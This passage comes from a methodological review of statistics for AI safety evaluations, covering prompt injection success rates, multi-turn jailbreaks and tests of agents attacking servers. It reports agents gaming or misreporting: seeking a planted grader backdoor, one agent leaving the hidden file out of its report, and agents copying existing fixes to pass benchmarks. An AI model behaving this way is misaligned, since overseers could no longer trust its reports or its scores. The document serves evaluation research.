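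Pooling all the runs also gives 23.5%, but only because Zhu and colleagues gave each task the same number of runs, which made sense for comparing tasks. The pooled figure does not measure the risk to a typical developer. A company that records what its developers ask for can weight the published rates by how often each type of task comes up, which gives a first estimate of its exposure to this kind of attack.

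The standard error of the weighted rate is

√( W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + W_H²p_H(1 − p_H)/n_H )

if the runs are independent, where n_h is the number of runs in stratum h. For the bug-fixing team it is about 1 percentage point. The choice of weights moves the answer by much more than that, so an interval around an overall rate means little unless the reader knows the mix behind it.

### When the pooled comparison is backwards

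The safer of two agents can look worse if the agents do different mixes of tasks. This could happen if one team mostly uses agent A to fix bugs, another mostly uses agent B to run tests, and someone compares how many of each agent's runs were exploited.

| | Running tests | Fixing bugs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |

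Agent B has the lower rate on both tasks, but its overall rate is twice as high because most of its runs were on the dangerous task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Standardising the rates means applying the same task weights to both agents. If each task makes up half the work, A's rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and B's is 15%. If bug-fixing makes up 70%, the rates are 15.5% and 9%. B's rate is lower on both tasks, so it is lower under any shared mix, by between 5 and 10 points.

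A significance test would not have caught the mistake. The pooled difference of 12 points has a p-value of about 0.03, which many readers would accept as proof that B is worse. The standardised difference of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so the runs don't show that B is safer either. Pooling hides the fact that 200 runs are too few to show whether B is safer or worse.

Uneven mixes arise easily in practice. In the Gray Swan competition, participants chose which scenarios to attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agent hijacking, reports per-task rates from a total of 26,220 attack runs on 19 models, but some tasks have results from only 12 models. A task without results from the most robust models would look more dangerous than it is, and *INFUSE* warns readers to consider this when they compare tasks.

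Standardising can't produce a ranking that holds for everyone if each agent is safer in some strata. Without standing instructions, Codex was exploited at nearly the same rate with GPT-5.4 (22.6% of runs) and GPT-5.5 (23.0%). GPT-5.5 had lower rates for preparing the environment (23.8% against 29.6%) and running tests (41.9% against 44.7%), but higher rates for features (15.6% against 11.9%) and bugs (10.6% against 4.4%). The overall rate for the bug-fixing team would be about 12% with GPT-5.4 and 16% with GPT-5.5. For a team that mostly runs tests, it would be about 36% and 34%. Both gaps could be due to chance, so the two models may well be equally safe for both teams, but the similar totals don't establish that.

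### Single messages and conversations in Cisco's test

Success rates differed much more between strata in Cisco's test of 15 closed models. The test measured direct attacks on base models, not the hijacking of agents. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 single messages and an average of 466 attacks spread over 97 longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. The table shows some of the attacks' success rates.

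| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |

Single-message attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite twelve times as often as against GPT-5.4, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all 15 models. Its overall rate would be lower than GPT-5.4's only if conversations made up more than about 65% of all attacks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that share, so it makes more sense to publish both rates, as Conley and Chang recommend, than to combine them.

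They have less support for treating the gap between the columns as the effect of persistence. The two tests classify their attacks differently and seem to cover different harmful requests, so a model's rate may have changed because the requests did. The ranking within each column doesn't have this problem.

For Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were independent, although about five share each conversation. The drop is still clear if each conversation counts as a single observation, with intervals of roughly 80% to 93% without reasoning and 34% to 53% with it. If a report names only "Grok 4.1 Fast", readers can't tell which rate applies to them. Reasoning doesn't always make models safer, since in Anthropic's tests it made one Claude model easier to hijack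 in the browser.

### Choosing strata before the test

A stratum is useful if the evaluator can identify it before the run starts, someone can estimate its share of real use, and there is reason to expect its rate to differ. Type of task meets all three conditions. So does reasoning mode, because the customer sets it.

Task types should be chosen because the agent is likely to act differently on them. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted user tasks by how completely the user had specified them, on the idea that an agent left to work out the action for itself should be easier to mislead. On fully specified tasks, the attack success rate never exceeded 25.4% in a set on coding projects and 15.3% in a set on shopping, whatever the attack or defence. On tasks that left the action open, it reached 77.8% in both sets. But in a third set, on daily life, every group of tasks had a rate above 66% when GPT-4o-mini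 ran without a defence. According to its logs, the agent made much the same tool calls for every kind of task in that set, so it met the planted instructions about as often. This may explain why no group had a low rate. A way of dividing tasks that separates high rates from low ones in one setting may therefore fail to do so in another.

Features that emerge only during a run, such as whether the agent opened the poisoned file, make poor strata. Splitting runs this way can help researchers understand how an attack works, as it did for Zhu and colleagues, but they can't choose in advance which runs will have the agent open the file. It can also make comparisons misleading. If a safeguard kept the agent away from the most obviously suspicious files, the ones it still opened would be well disguised. The exploitation rate among runs with an opened file could then rise even though fewer runs overall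 ended in an exploit.

### Dividing the runs among the strata

How many runs each stratum should get depends on whether the evaluator wants one overall rate or a comparison between strata. For an overall rate, there is a classical rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply to the evaluation of AI models. It allocates runs in proportion to the stratum's weight times its standard deviation:

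n_h ∝ W_h √( p_h(1 − p_h) )

The square root is largest when the exploitation rate is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. An evaluator therefore needs few runs to estimate the rate precisely in a stratum where nearly every run ends the same way. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about checking a model's answers.

Suppose the bug-fixing team can do 400 runs and CIPR's rates are correct. The table compares three ways to divide the runs. The last column gives the half-width of a 95% Wilson interval for the test-running rate alone.

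| Method | Fixing bugs | Running tests | Environment | Features | Standard error, overall rate | Margin, running tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.1 points | ±9.6 points |
| By share of work | 280 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.7 points | ±14.7 points |
| Neyman | 242 | 61 | 53 | 44 | 1.6 points | ±12.1 points |

Neyman's rule gives the most precise overall rate, but it barely improves on dividing the runs according to each task type's share of the work, which can be done without knowing the rates. Giving every task type the same number of runs makes the overall rate less precise but gives a better estimate of how dangerous it is to run tests. A team that wants to know which tasks to restrict should accept that loss of precision in the overall rate.

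Measured gains from clever allocation have also been moderate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that equal and proportional division each reduced squared error by about 9% compared with sampling without strata, and an approximate version of Neyman's rule reduced it by 16%. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) treated every task as its own stratum and tried to give more runs to tasks with less predictable outcomes. They measured correct answers on science, mathematics and programming questions, with no attacker involved. Compared with giving every task the same number of runs, their method cut the variance of the average score by 12.8% with a budget of 8 runs per task and by 33.6% with a budget of 64. Equal allocation would need about 50% more runs to match the 33.6% cut. If they had known every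 task's success rate in advance, they could have cut the variance by about 60%.

Applying the rule requires the rates that the test is supposed to find. The usual solution is to estimate them from a pilot, a small first round of runs, but a pilot can be badly misleading when exploits are rare. With a true rate of 8.6%, ten bug-fixing runs have a 41% chance of containing no exploit. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule, applied literally, would give no further runs to the task that makes up 70% of the team's work. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules that treat estimates from small pilots as exact can increase the squared error more than tenfold. Their method allows for the uncertainty in each estimate. Shen and colleagues combine information from all tasks, so a task with no exploits in its pilot still gets a positive estimate. For an evaluator with four strata,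 it would be simpler to divide the runs by share of work and set a minimum for each stratum.

If runs differ in cost, the formula divides each stratum's number of runs by the square root of the cost per run. A task that costs four times as much per run should get half the runs it otherwise would.

### Small cells and striking subgroups

Every further division leaves fewer runs in each cell. CIPR has about 480 runs per task, which gives a margin of error of 3 to 4 points if the runs are independent. Each of its 48 cells has only 40 runs, so a rate near 45% has a margin of about 15 points. Cisco's breakdown of conversations by model and subject has only five attacks in most cells. If all 15 models had the same true rate of 30% on some subject, two or three would be expected to show 0% by chance, and a reader might mistake them for unusually safe models. Conley and Chang say such cells are hypotheses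 to test again with more attacks.

Across all tasks in CIPR, the standing instructions seem to make no difference to the attack success rate, which was 22.6% without them and 22.3% with both productivity advice and security rules. Adding up the cells by task shows changes in opposite directions. With the advice and rules, the rate for preparing the environment fell from 29.6% to 18.8%, while the rate for fixing bugs rose from 4.4% to 11.9%. Each change has a p-value of about 0.02 on its own, and results like these make it tempting to look through the cells for something remarkable.

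Opposite effects can cancel out in a total. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) found something similar in tests for social bias. Training a model to be fairer about one characteristic made bias against several others significantly worse in ambiguous contexts, but it appeared to have no side effects until the researchers separated those contexts from the rest.

In CIPR, though, the pattern comes from looking at the results first. The benchmark allows three unusual wordings to be compared with the plain one, and two sets of standing instructions with none, on each of four tasks, which makes 20 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one with a p-value below 0.05, and there are three. The third is a terse wording of the request, which went with a drop from 28.7% to 13.3% for preparing the environment but slightly higher rates for bugs and features. At least one of the three effects may therefore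 be real, but the data don't show which. The security rules may also have had little to do with the rise in the rate for fixing bugs, which was already 9.6% with productivity advice alone.

Zhu and colleagues tabulated the rates for every cell but discussed the standing instructions only in total, concluding that security rules make agents raise more alarms without clearly preventing attacks. That reading is cautious, but it leaves out a possible benefit in one task and a possible harm in another. A new experiment with about 200 bug-fixing runs with the advice and rules and 200 without them would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.4% to 11.9%. More runs would be wise, because an effect picked out for its size usually turns out smaller when it is measured again.

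## A study of prompt wording, before and after its revision

A sentence in an agent's standing instructions can also affect whether the agent itself cheats. In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) changed one sentence at a time in the instructions of coding agents and measured how often the agents tried to exploit a weakness planted in the program that graded their work.

In each run, the agent had to solve a simple programming exercise, such as sorting a list, and check its solution with a test program. A hidden file made the test program report full marks whatever the code did. The instructions always told the agent to respect all rules and access policies, and one other sentence varied across 37 conditions. Some versions presented the task as a puzzle or as a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking game in which players search a system for a hidden token. Others promised a bonus,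 threatened dismissal, praised the agent's talent or assured it that nothing it did would last.

Mouzouni published the study in April 2026 and later revised it. The table compares the April text with the revised abstract.

| | April text | Revised abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | about 10,000 | 4,968 valid of 7,400 attempted |
| Models | seven | four |
| Comparisons that survived correction | three on Claude Sonnet 4 | two of 144 |
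| Claude Sonnet 4, baseline | 0% to 2% per batch | 0 of 150 over three batches |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two highest rates | 38–40% and 32–34% | 39% and 34% |
| Name of the outcome | exploitation | backdoor-seeking |

The revised abstract refers to four models but names five. Four fits the arithmetic, since 37 conditions with 50 runs each on four models make 7,400 runs, and comparing 36 sentences with a baseline on four models makes 144 comparisons.

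The main result hardly changed. In the April text, the puzzle and capture-the-flag sentences produced the two highest rates on Claude Sonnet 4, and the revised figures match those rates closely. The revision did change how much a reader can conclude about everything else.

### Looking for a backdoor and using it

In the April text, a run counted as exploitation if any command, file path or text from the agent contained one of a list of words associated with the weakness. This scorer can't distinguish an agent that looks at the hidden file from one that relies on it, so "backdoor-seeking" is a more accurate name than "exploitation".

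Two logged runs show how broad the older name was. In one, the agent's prompt included the capture-the-flag sentence, and the agent found the hidden file, wrote a correct solution and reported the backdoor. In the other, the agent renamed the hidden file so that it no longer worked, confirmed that its own code passed without it, and handed in a report that never mentioned the file. Neither agent needed the false full marks that the file offered. A careful engineer checking whether the code worked would also have renamed the file, though Mouzouni interprets the renaming as removing the evidence. Only leaving the file out of the report is clearly a fault.

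These logs come from a separate set of five runs per condition. The main study saved no such logs, so nobody can rescore its runs with a stricter definition. Mouzouni thinks the published rates are probably too low because an agent could exploit the weakness without using any of the listed words. But the rates could just as well overstate how often agents cheated. When the prompt included an instruction to check for hidden files, 18% of runs on Claude Sonnet 4 counted as exploitation, even though an agent that opened such a file was following its instructions.

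Other studies that score attempts and successes separately have found large gaps between them. In *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which looks for cheating by coding agents on software benchmarks, three language-model judges unanimously found exploit attempts in 82.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's runs with network access, but successes in only 13.6%. GLM-5.3-Flash without network access attempted an exploit in 51.0% of runs, with no successes by unanimous judgment. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents playing games against each other, and uses the attempt rate as its main measure. An attempt rate helps show what an agent is inclined to do, but it can greatly overstate how often the agent succeeds.

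### Why the same baseline gave 8% and then 16%

In a side experiment, Mouzouni replaced the hidden file with a secret stored in the system's settings, where it was easier to find. Given the plain baseline instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the secret in 4 of 50 runs (8%) in one batch and 8 of 50 (16%) in another.

Chance is enough to explain the difference between the two batches. By Fisher's exact test, which Mouzouni uses throughout, two groups with the same true rate would split the exploits at least this unevenly 36% of the time. The batches may also have differed in some real way, for example because the provider had changed the model or its servers were busier, but two batches are too few to tell.

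Suppose, though, that the prompt in the later batch had included a new sentence. The researcher would have seen the exploitation rate double and might have attributed the increase to the sentence. An evaluator can guard against this by running the prompt with and without the sentence in every batch, so that anything peculiar to that day affects both conditions. The batches then serve as strata, and the evaluator compares the two conditions within each one. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents allocate repeated measurements, follows this practice in its prompt checks by rerunning the original prompts on the same day as a corrected version.

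*The Envelope Layer* (2026) tests whether labelling a message as coming from another agent helps the target agent resist data theft. With the OpenClaw agent, the attack success rate was 73% in 100 runs without a label and 49% in 100 runs with a weak one. The unlabelled runs took place on a different day from the labelled ones, so the 24-point drop includes the effect of any other change between the days. A difference this size is unlikely to be chance, but the design can't show how much of it comes from the label.

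### Combining batches with the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test

Statisticians developed the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test in the 1950s for data of this kind. It compares the two conditions within each batch and then combines the results across batches.

Suppose that batch i has n₁ᵢ runs with the new sentence and n₀ᵢ with the baseline, Nᵢ in total. Of these, mᵢ end in an exploit, including aᵢ with the new sentence. If the sentence makes no difference, the mᵢ exploits are spread at random over the Nᵢ runs. The expected number with the new sentence is then

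eᵢ = n₁ᵢ mᵢ / Nᵢ

and its variance is

vᵢ = n₁ᵢ n₀ᵢ mᵢ (Nᵢ − mᵢ) / ( Nᵢ² (Nᵢ − 1) )

The test statistic adds the differences over all batches before squaring:

( Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) )² / Σvᵢ

If the sentence has no effect, this follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so a value above 3.84 gives a p-value below 0.05.

If a batch has no exploits in 50 baseline runs and five in 50 runs with a new sentence in the prompt, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.056, which most researchers would call inconclusive. If three batches have this result, each has 5 exploits in the new-sentence runs where 2.5 were expected, with a variance of 1.2. A stratified test that combines the batches gives a statistic of 7.5²/3.6 = 15.6 and a p-value of about 0.0001.

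The fall is sharp because chance would rarely produce the same lopsided split three times. If the sentence has no effect, about one batch in 36 would have all five exploits in the runs with the sentence. That would happen in three batches in a row only about once in 45,000 experiments, or once in 22,000 if the opposite result would have counted as equally striking. This exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.00004. A common formula with a small-sample correction gives 0.0002, which leads to the same conclusion.

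Adding up the three batches, to get 0 of 150 against 15 of 150, would give much the same answer here because every batch had equal numbers of both conditions. The results can differ when the numbers are uneven. In the extreme case, where a batch contains only one condition, aᵢ equals eᵢ, vᵢ is zero, and the batch adds nothing to either sum. A baseline run only on Monday and a new sentence run only on Friday would therefore provide no evidence in this test, whereas adding up the runs would compare them as if the day made no difference.

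*The Envelope Layer* uses the same test with the five underlying models as strata. Stratifying by model prevents an easily attacked model from distorting the comparison, but it can't remove a difference between days.

For the two strong sentences in Mouzouni's study, the statistic is about 72 and 61 if the exploits were spread evenly over the three batches. Repetition was hardly needed to establish an effect, since a single batch with 17 exploits in 50 runs against none in 50 has a p-value of about three in a million. The repeated batches are more useful for showing that the rates are stable. In the April text, the rates stayed within two points of each other between batches.

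The test can miss the effect of a sentence that raises the rate in some batches and lowers it in others, because the differences cancel. It also assumes that runs within a batch are independent. Mouzouni argues that they are, because every run had its own combination of exercise, file name and file location. But there were only ten exercises, so a batch of 50 runs uses each about five times, and an agent may treat the same exercise similarly whatever the file is called.

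Elsewhere in the April text, the exploitation rate seems to depend heavily on the choice of exercise. Under an openly permissive prompt with no rule against cheating, the rate was 97% when all 30 runs used the same exercise. It was 27% under a similar prompt on 30 different tasks.

### Correcting for 144 comparisons

When a study makes many comparisons, as CIPR does, some can appear significant by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 144 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, to count as significant. The probability of one or more false alarms in the whole set is then at most 5%.

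The April text applied a threshold of 0.05/37, or 0.00135, to each model separately. Three sentences passed it on Claude Sonnet 4. With the third, which suggested that the project might contain hidden surprises, the model exploited in 11 of 50 runs, compared with 0 of 50 at baseline (p = 0.0005). That p-value meets the threshold for 37 comparisons but not the one for 144, so the stricter correction would have left only two significant sentences even with identical data.

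Either count is defensible. Someone interested only in Claude Sonnet 4 has no reason to correct its results for tests on other models. A claim about whichever result stands out across the whole study needs the larger count. But a researcher who chooses the count after seeing the p-values can choose which findings stay significant. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its compliance with banking rules, avoided this by fixing its hypotheses and tests before any run.

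That study uses Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction when comparing pairs of harnesses. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The result for the third sentence would still have failed the correction under Holm's method, where its threshold would have been 0.05/142.

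A threshold this strict misses moderate effects. With 50 runs per condition and no exploits at baseline, a sentence must produce at least 12 exploits, a rate of 24%, to remain significant after correction for 144 comparisons. The 142 comparisons that were not significant may therefore include sentences whose effects would matter to any developer.

Combining results across models can recover some of them. The table shows the April counts for the capture-the-flag sentence on three models other than Claude. Mouzouni gives the baselines only as rates or ranges, so the table uses the baseline counts that reproduce the published p-values.

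| Model | Capture-the-flag sentence | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.013 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.117 |

None of these passes either threshold alone. Stratifying by the three models gives a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel statistic of 15.2 and a p-value of about 0.0001, which would remain significant after correction for all 36 sentences. GPT-4.1 had no exploits in either condition, so including it does not change the result. On the April counts, the sentence probably affects more than one developer's models, which a table of 144 separate verdicts would not show.

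### No effect found is not the same as no effect

The April text reports that nine of twelve kinds of sentence had no detectable effect, and advises developers not to put much effort into guarding against them. Whether the advice is sound depends on the study's *power*, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if one existed.

Mouzouni acknowledges having only about 30% power to detect a true rate of 5% against a baseline of zero, but the actual power is much lower. With no exploits in 50 baseline runs, a condition needs at least 6 exploits in 50 runs for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05, even without any correction. If the true rate is 5%, a condition reaches 6 exploits in about 4% of experiments. The usual normal approximation gives a power of roughly 36%, but it is unreliable with so few exploits.

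Each condition would need about 160 runs for 80% power, or more than 300 with the correction for 144 comparisons. *The Envelope Layer* handles this better. It reports the smallest difference it can detect, about 43 points with 20 runs per condition and 19 points with 100, and treats its 20-run cells as descriptive only.

Despite the low power, the intervals still rule out high rates. The April abstract applies an upper limit of about 7% to all the ineffective sentences. That limit is for 50 runs without an exploit, but several of the sentences had one exploit in 50 runs, for which the Clopper-Pearson limit is 10.6%. It is therefore fair to conclude that none of them comes close to the puzzle sentence's rate of 39%. Mouzouni acknowledges that rates of 3% to 7% remain possible, but still calls these kinds of manipulation ineffective when advising developers. At a rate of 3%, an agent that performs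 1,000 such tasks a day would look for the backdoor about 30 times a day.

The type of weakness may also have hidden some effects. The baseline for the hidden file was near zero, so a sentence with a weak effect may not have produced any exploits. The secret in the system's settings had a baseline of 12% over the two batches. The puzzle sentence raised the rate to 68% for the secret and 40% for the hidden file. A third weakness, a setting in a configuration file, was so hard to exploit that the rate was only 2% with the same sentence. Mouzouni didn't test the supposedly ineffective sentences on the secret, where a smaller effect might have been visible.

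The April text's most striking null result is that GPT-4.1 produced no exploits in 1,850 runs. Mouzouni calls the model "categorically immune" and gives an upper limit of 0.2% on its exploitation rate for all conditions combined. Because that limit comes from pooled runs, it applies only to the average and doesn't rule out a 7% rate for a single prompt sentence.

To claim that a sentence has a negligible effect, a researcher has to name the largest effect that would count as negligible, preferably before the test, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. If the limit is a rate of 1%, each sentence needs about 300 runs without an exploit, as in the calculation for clean records.

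### Bounds for missing runs

The April text describes nearly all cells as complete, with 45 to 49 runs in some because access to the models was limited. The revised abstract reports that 2,432 of the 7,400 attempted runs, or 33%, produced no valid result. That leaves an average of about 34 valid runs per cell.

Dividing the exploits by the valid runs assumes that the missing runs would have turned out like the others. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by calculating the two extreme cases. If x of v valid runs end in an exploit and the evaluator attempted n, the rate for all n runs must lie between

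x / n and (x + n − v) / n

The lower bound counts every missing run as free of exploits, and the upper bound counts every one as an exploit. With 5 exploits in 33 valid runs out of 50 attempted, the observed rate is 15%, but the rate across all 50 could be anywhere from 10% to 44%. With no exploits in 33 valid runs, the range is 0% to 34%. The range is always as wide as the share of missing runs, so repeating the experiment with the same share missing wouldn't narrow it.

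These bounds cover only the 50 runs. For the underlying rate, combining the lower confidence limit for 5 of 50 with the upper limit for 22 of 50 gives a range of 3% to 59%. An evaluator can conclude very little from a null result in a cell with this many missing runs without showing that the failures were unrelated to what the agent was doing.

Missing results add much less uncertainty when there are fewer of them. Gu and colleagues had five models play 28 game scenarios, three times each, that were designed to tempt them into exploiting a loophole. They obtained usable labels for 369 of 420 episodes and report an attempt rate of 30.3%, with an interval from 19.2% to 42.2%. The rate would be roughly 27% if none of the 51 unlabeled episodes contained an attempt, and roughly 39% if all of them did. These bounds are approximate because the reported rate gives every scenario equal weight. With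 12% of the labels missing, the small number of scenarios causes more uncertainty than the missing labels do.

Missing runs are also unlikely to overturn the main result for Claude Sonnet 4. A baseline of 0 of 150 over three batches suggests that all 150 baseline runs were valid. Even if a third of the runs with the two strong sentences had failed, and none of them would have counted as backdoor-seeking, the rates would fall from 39% and 34% to 26% and 23%, still far above the baseline's upper limit of 2.4%.

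## Runs that failed, were cut short or were hard to classify

A technical failure does more harm when the evaluator records it as something the agent did than when the run is missing, because a missing run leaves a visible gap in the data. Erdem made this mistake in an early draft of the 400-run study, in which four older models each attacked a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times. The draft reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to attack in 42% of runs, but when Erdem went back to the logs, he found no refusals. Anthropic's service had run out of capacity, and the test program had recorded the resulting error messages as refusals.

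In this study, agents tried to exploit a server running three services with planted weaknesses. A run counted as full exploitation if the agent exploited all three services within 25 turns. The table shows how each model's 100 runs ended.

| Model | Full exploitation | Service errors | Turn limit came first | Agent stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
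| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 0 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 0 | 3 | 72 |

Service errors account for all 39 of Claude's failures. Its exploitation rate is therefore 61% among all runs started and 100% among runs completed.

The 61% estimates how often the attack works for someone using this test program when Anthropic's service is unreliable. The 100% estimates how often Claude succeeds when the service keeps responding, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower bound of 94%, based on 61 successes in 61 runs. The 100% figure is the better measure of the danger because an attacker can easily restart an interrupted run.

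The second figure has a small flaw, because whether a run counted as completed depended partly on its outcome. Service errors occurred in 42 runs. Erdem classed the three that recovered and succeeded as successes and the other 39 as service errors. A run in which the agent recovered from an error and then failed through its own fault would also have been classed as a service error. Leaving out all 42 runs avoids the problem and gives 58 successes in 58 runs, so the flaw doesn't change the success rate here.

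Excluding only the failed runs that contain errors could make a large difference to the measured success rate of a less reliable agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs, and a harmless error occurs in half of the successes and half of the failures. Out of 100 runs, the evaluator would keep 50 successes and 25 failures, and would measure a success rate of 67% instead of 50%.

### How the errors changed the comparison

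Erdem argues that the service errors leave 61 usable runs and do not bias Claude's exploitation rate. But the tables comparing the models count all 100 runs, treating the 39 interrupted ones as failures. On that count, Gemini's full-exploitation rate is 24 points higher than Claude's (p < 0.001). If runs with service errors are left out, Claude's rate is 15 points higher than Gemini's (p ≈ 0.001).

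The errors also made Claude look faster than Gemini. Its runs averaged 11.4 turns, significantly fewer than Gemini's 16.2. But the 32 runs with the most errors averaged only 3.2 turns, and among fully successful runs the two models averaged nearly the same number of turns.

The logs showed that the 91 supposed refusals were overload errors. All consisted of the same message, which arrived after about half a second, while Claude's real answers took 2 to 5 seconds. In one run, Claude carried out four steps of the attack before the message appeared, though its instructions stayed the same throughout. Claude's exploitation rate for the web service fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50, while no other model's rate declined over time. Other developers had reported the same error that night.

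The corrected finding of no refusals is limited to a prompt that described the attack as an authorised security test, because Erdem did not try any other description. For Claude, only the 58 runs without errors fully show its behaviour, and no refusals in 58 runs is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 6%.

Runs that reach a turn limit should be treated differently from runs affected by an outage. GPT-4o-mini reached the 25-turn limit in 72 runs, and in 49 of those it had already exploited all three services. Leaving out all 72 would give 7 successes in 28 runs, or 25%. Leaving out only the 23 failures would give 56 successes in 77 runs, or 73%. The limit was part of the test and applied to every model, so it makes sense to count all 100 runs and report a success rate of 56% within 25 turns.

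Erdem's 100 runs per model are the runs that the test program kept, which may not be all the runs it started. The program automatically deleted any run in which it could not identify a single phase of the attack, on the assumption that the service had failed completely, and tried again up to three times. A run in which the service failed only partly usually counted against the model.

### Unplanned differences between the models

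Erdem intended to run every model at a temperature of 0.3, but the program sent no temperature setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem therefore leaves Claude out of the comparison of how varied the attacks were, but keeps it in the comparison of exploitation rates, arguing that temperature shouldn't shift those systematically. This is doubtful, because in the coding experiment described earlier, one agent solved about a third fewer tasks at temperature zero than at its recommended temperature.

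The models also differed in how much of the conversation they could see. Qwen, which ran on a local machine, kept all of it, while the three cloud models kept only the opening and the last ten messages. This difference matters when comparing how often agents took login details they had found on one service and tried them on another. Qwen did so in 57% of runs, GPT-4o-mini did in 49%, and Claude and Gemini never did.

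The paper's abstract links this behaviour to longer retained history, but GPT-4o-mini had the same short window as Claude and Gemini. The order of attack explains the behaviour at least as well. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini usually began with the service where the login details were stored, so they had them early, while Claude and Gemini usually began elsewhere. Erdem would have to rerun Qwen with the short window to find out how much the history matters.

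Each model also ran in its own block of between 5 and 21 hours. Two models ran on one copy of the server and two on another, so differences between models are mixed up with differences between days and machines. Rotating the models from run to run would have avoided this. It would also have spread Claude's runs over 60 hours instead of seven, so the outage might have spoiled fewer of them.

### Attempted, successful and useful exploits

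Even when a run finishes normally, evaluators can disagree about whether an exploit took place. *Shortcutting the Fix*, by four researchers at Nvidia, measured how often coding agents exploited tasks by looking for an existing solution instead of writing their own. Three open models worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 113 from the DeepSWE benchmark (unrelated to the DeepSWE-preview model above), with three runs per task in each condition.

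The same three models then read and judged the record of every run. A run counted as an attempted exploit if the agent tried to obtain a solution, and as a successful one if what it found also helped. The resolved rate counts only successful exploits in runs where the final code passed the tests. The table shows the rates on SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without network access.

| Agent | Attempted | Successful | Successful and task resolved |
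|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, network | 60.7% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no network | 58.7% | 25.2% | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, network | 84.7% | 71.2% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, no network | 83.3% | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, network | 90.1% | 79.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, no network | 91.0% | 34.0% | 26.3% |

Cutting off the network did not reduce exploit attempts, but it reduced successful exploits by between two fifths and two thirds. A reader needs the third measure to judge how far to trust the benchmark scores.

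In nearly all the successful exploits without network access, the agent reproduced a published fix it remembered from its training data. The judges had to infer this from the agent's written reasoning, and they often disagreed. In 25.1% of DeepSeek's runs on DeepSWE without network access, they split over whether it had succeeded, the highest share in the study. The success rate therefore depends on how many judges must agree that a run succeeded.

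| Judges who must find a successful exploit | Network | No network |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| At least two (the paper's rule) | 17.4% | 24.0% |
| At least one | about 22% | about 38% |

Cutting off the network seems to have made successful exploits more common under the majority rule but made almost no difference under the unanimous rule. The paper's conclusion that exploits are widespread doesn't depend on which rule is used, though a claim about the network's effect on DeepSeek would.

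Two of the researchers read 400 Qwen runs themselves to check the judges. Their labels matched the judges' majority verdict in 87.8% of runs on whether Qwen attempted an exploit, and in 82.3% on whether it succeeded. Agreement was lowest, at 70%, on success in the 100 runs with ordinary instructions and no network. The researchers found 24 successful exploits there and the judges found 30, but only 12 runs appeared in both counts. Two raters who assigned those totals at random would agree on about 60% of runs, so 70% is a poor result.

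Only one person read each run, so the check did not measure how often two people would agree. The least clear exploits may have no reliable answer to compare the judges with.

### Three ways to count runs with cheating

When an agent successfully uses an exploit, an evaluator can accept the result, discard the run, or count it as a failure. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 89.6% of the SWE-bench Multilingual tasks with network access, and in 72.1% of all runs it solved the task with help from an exploit. The researchers also tested an added instruction that told agents to write their own solution and forbade outside help. The table shows the results under each of the three scoring rules, with and without this instruction.

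| Runs with a successful exploit | Ordinary instructions | Told to work independently |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted if the tests passed | 89.6% | 76.9% |
| Discarded | 84% | 78% |
| Counted as failures | 17.5% | 71.2% |

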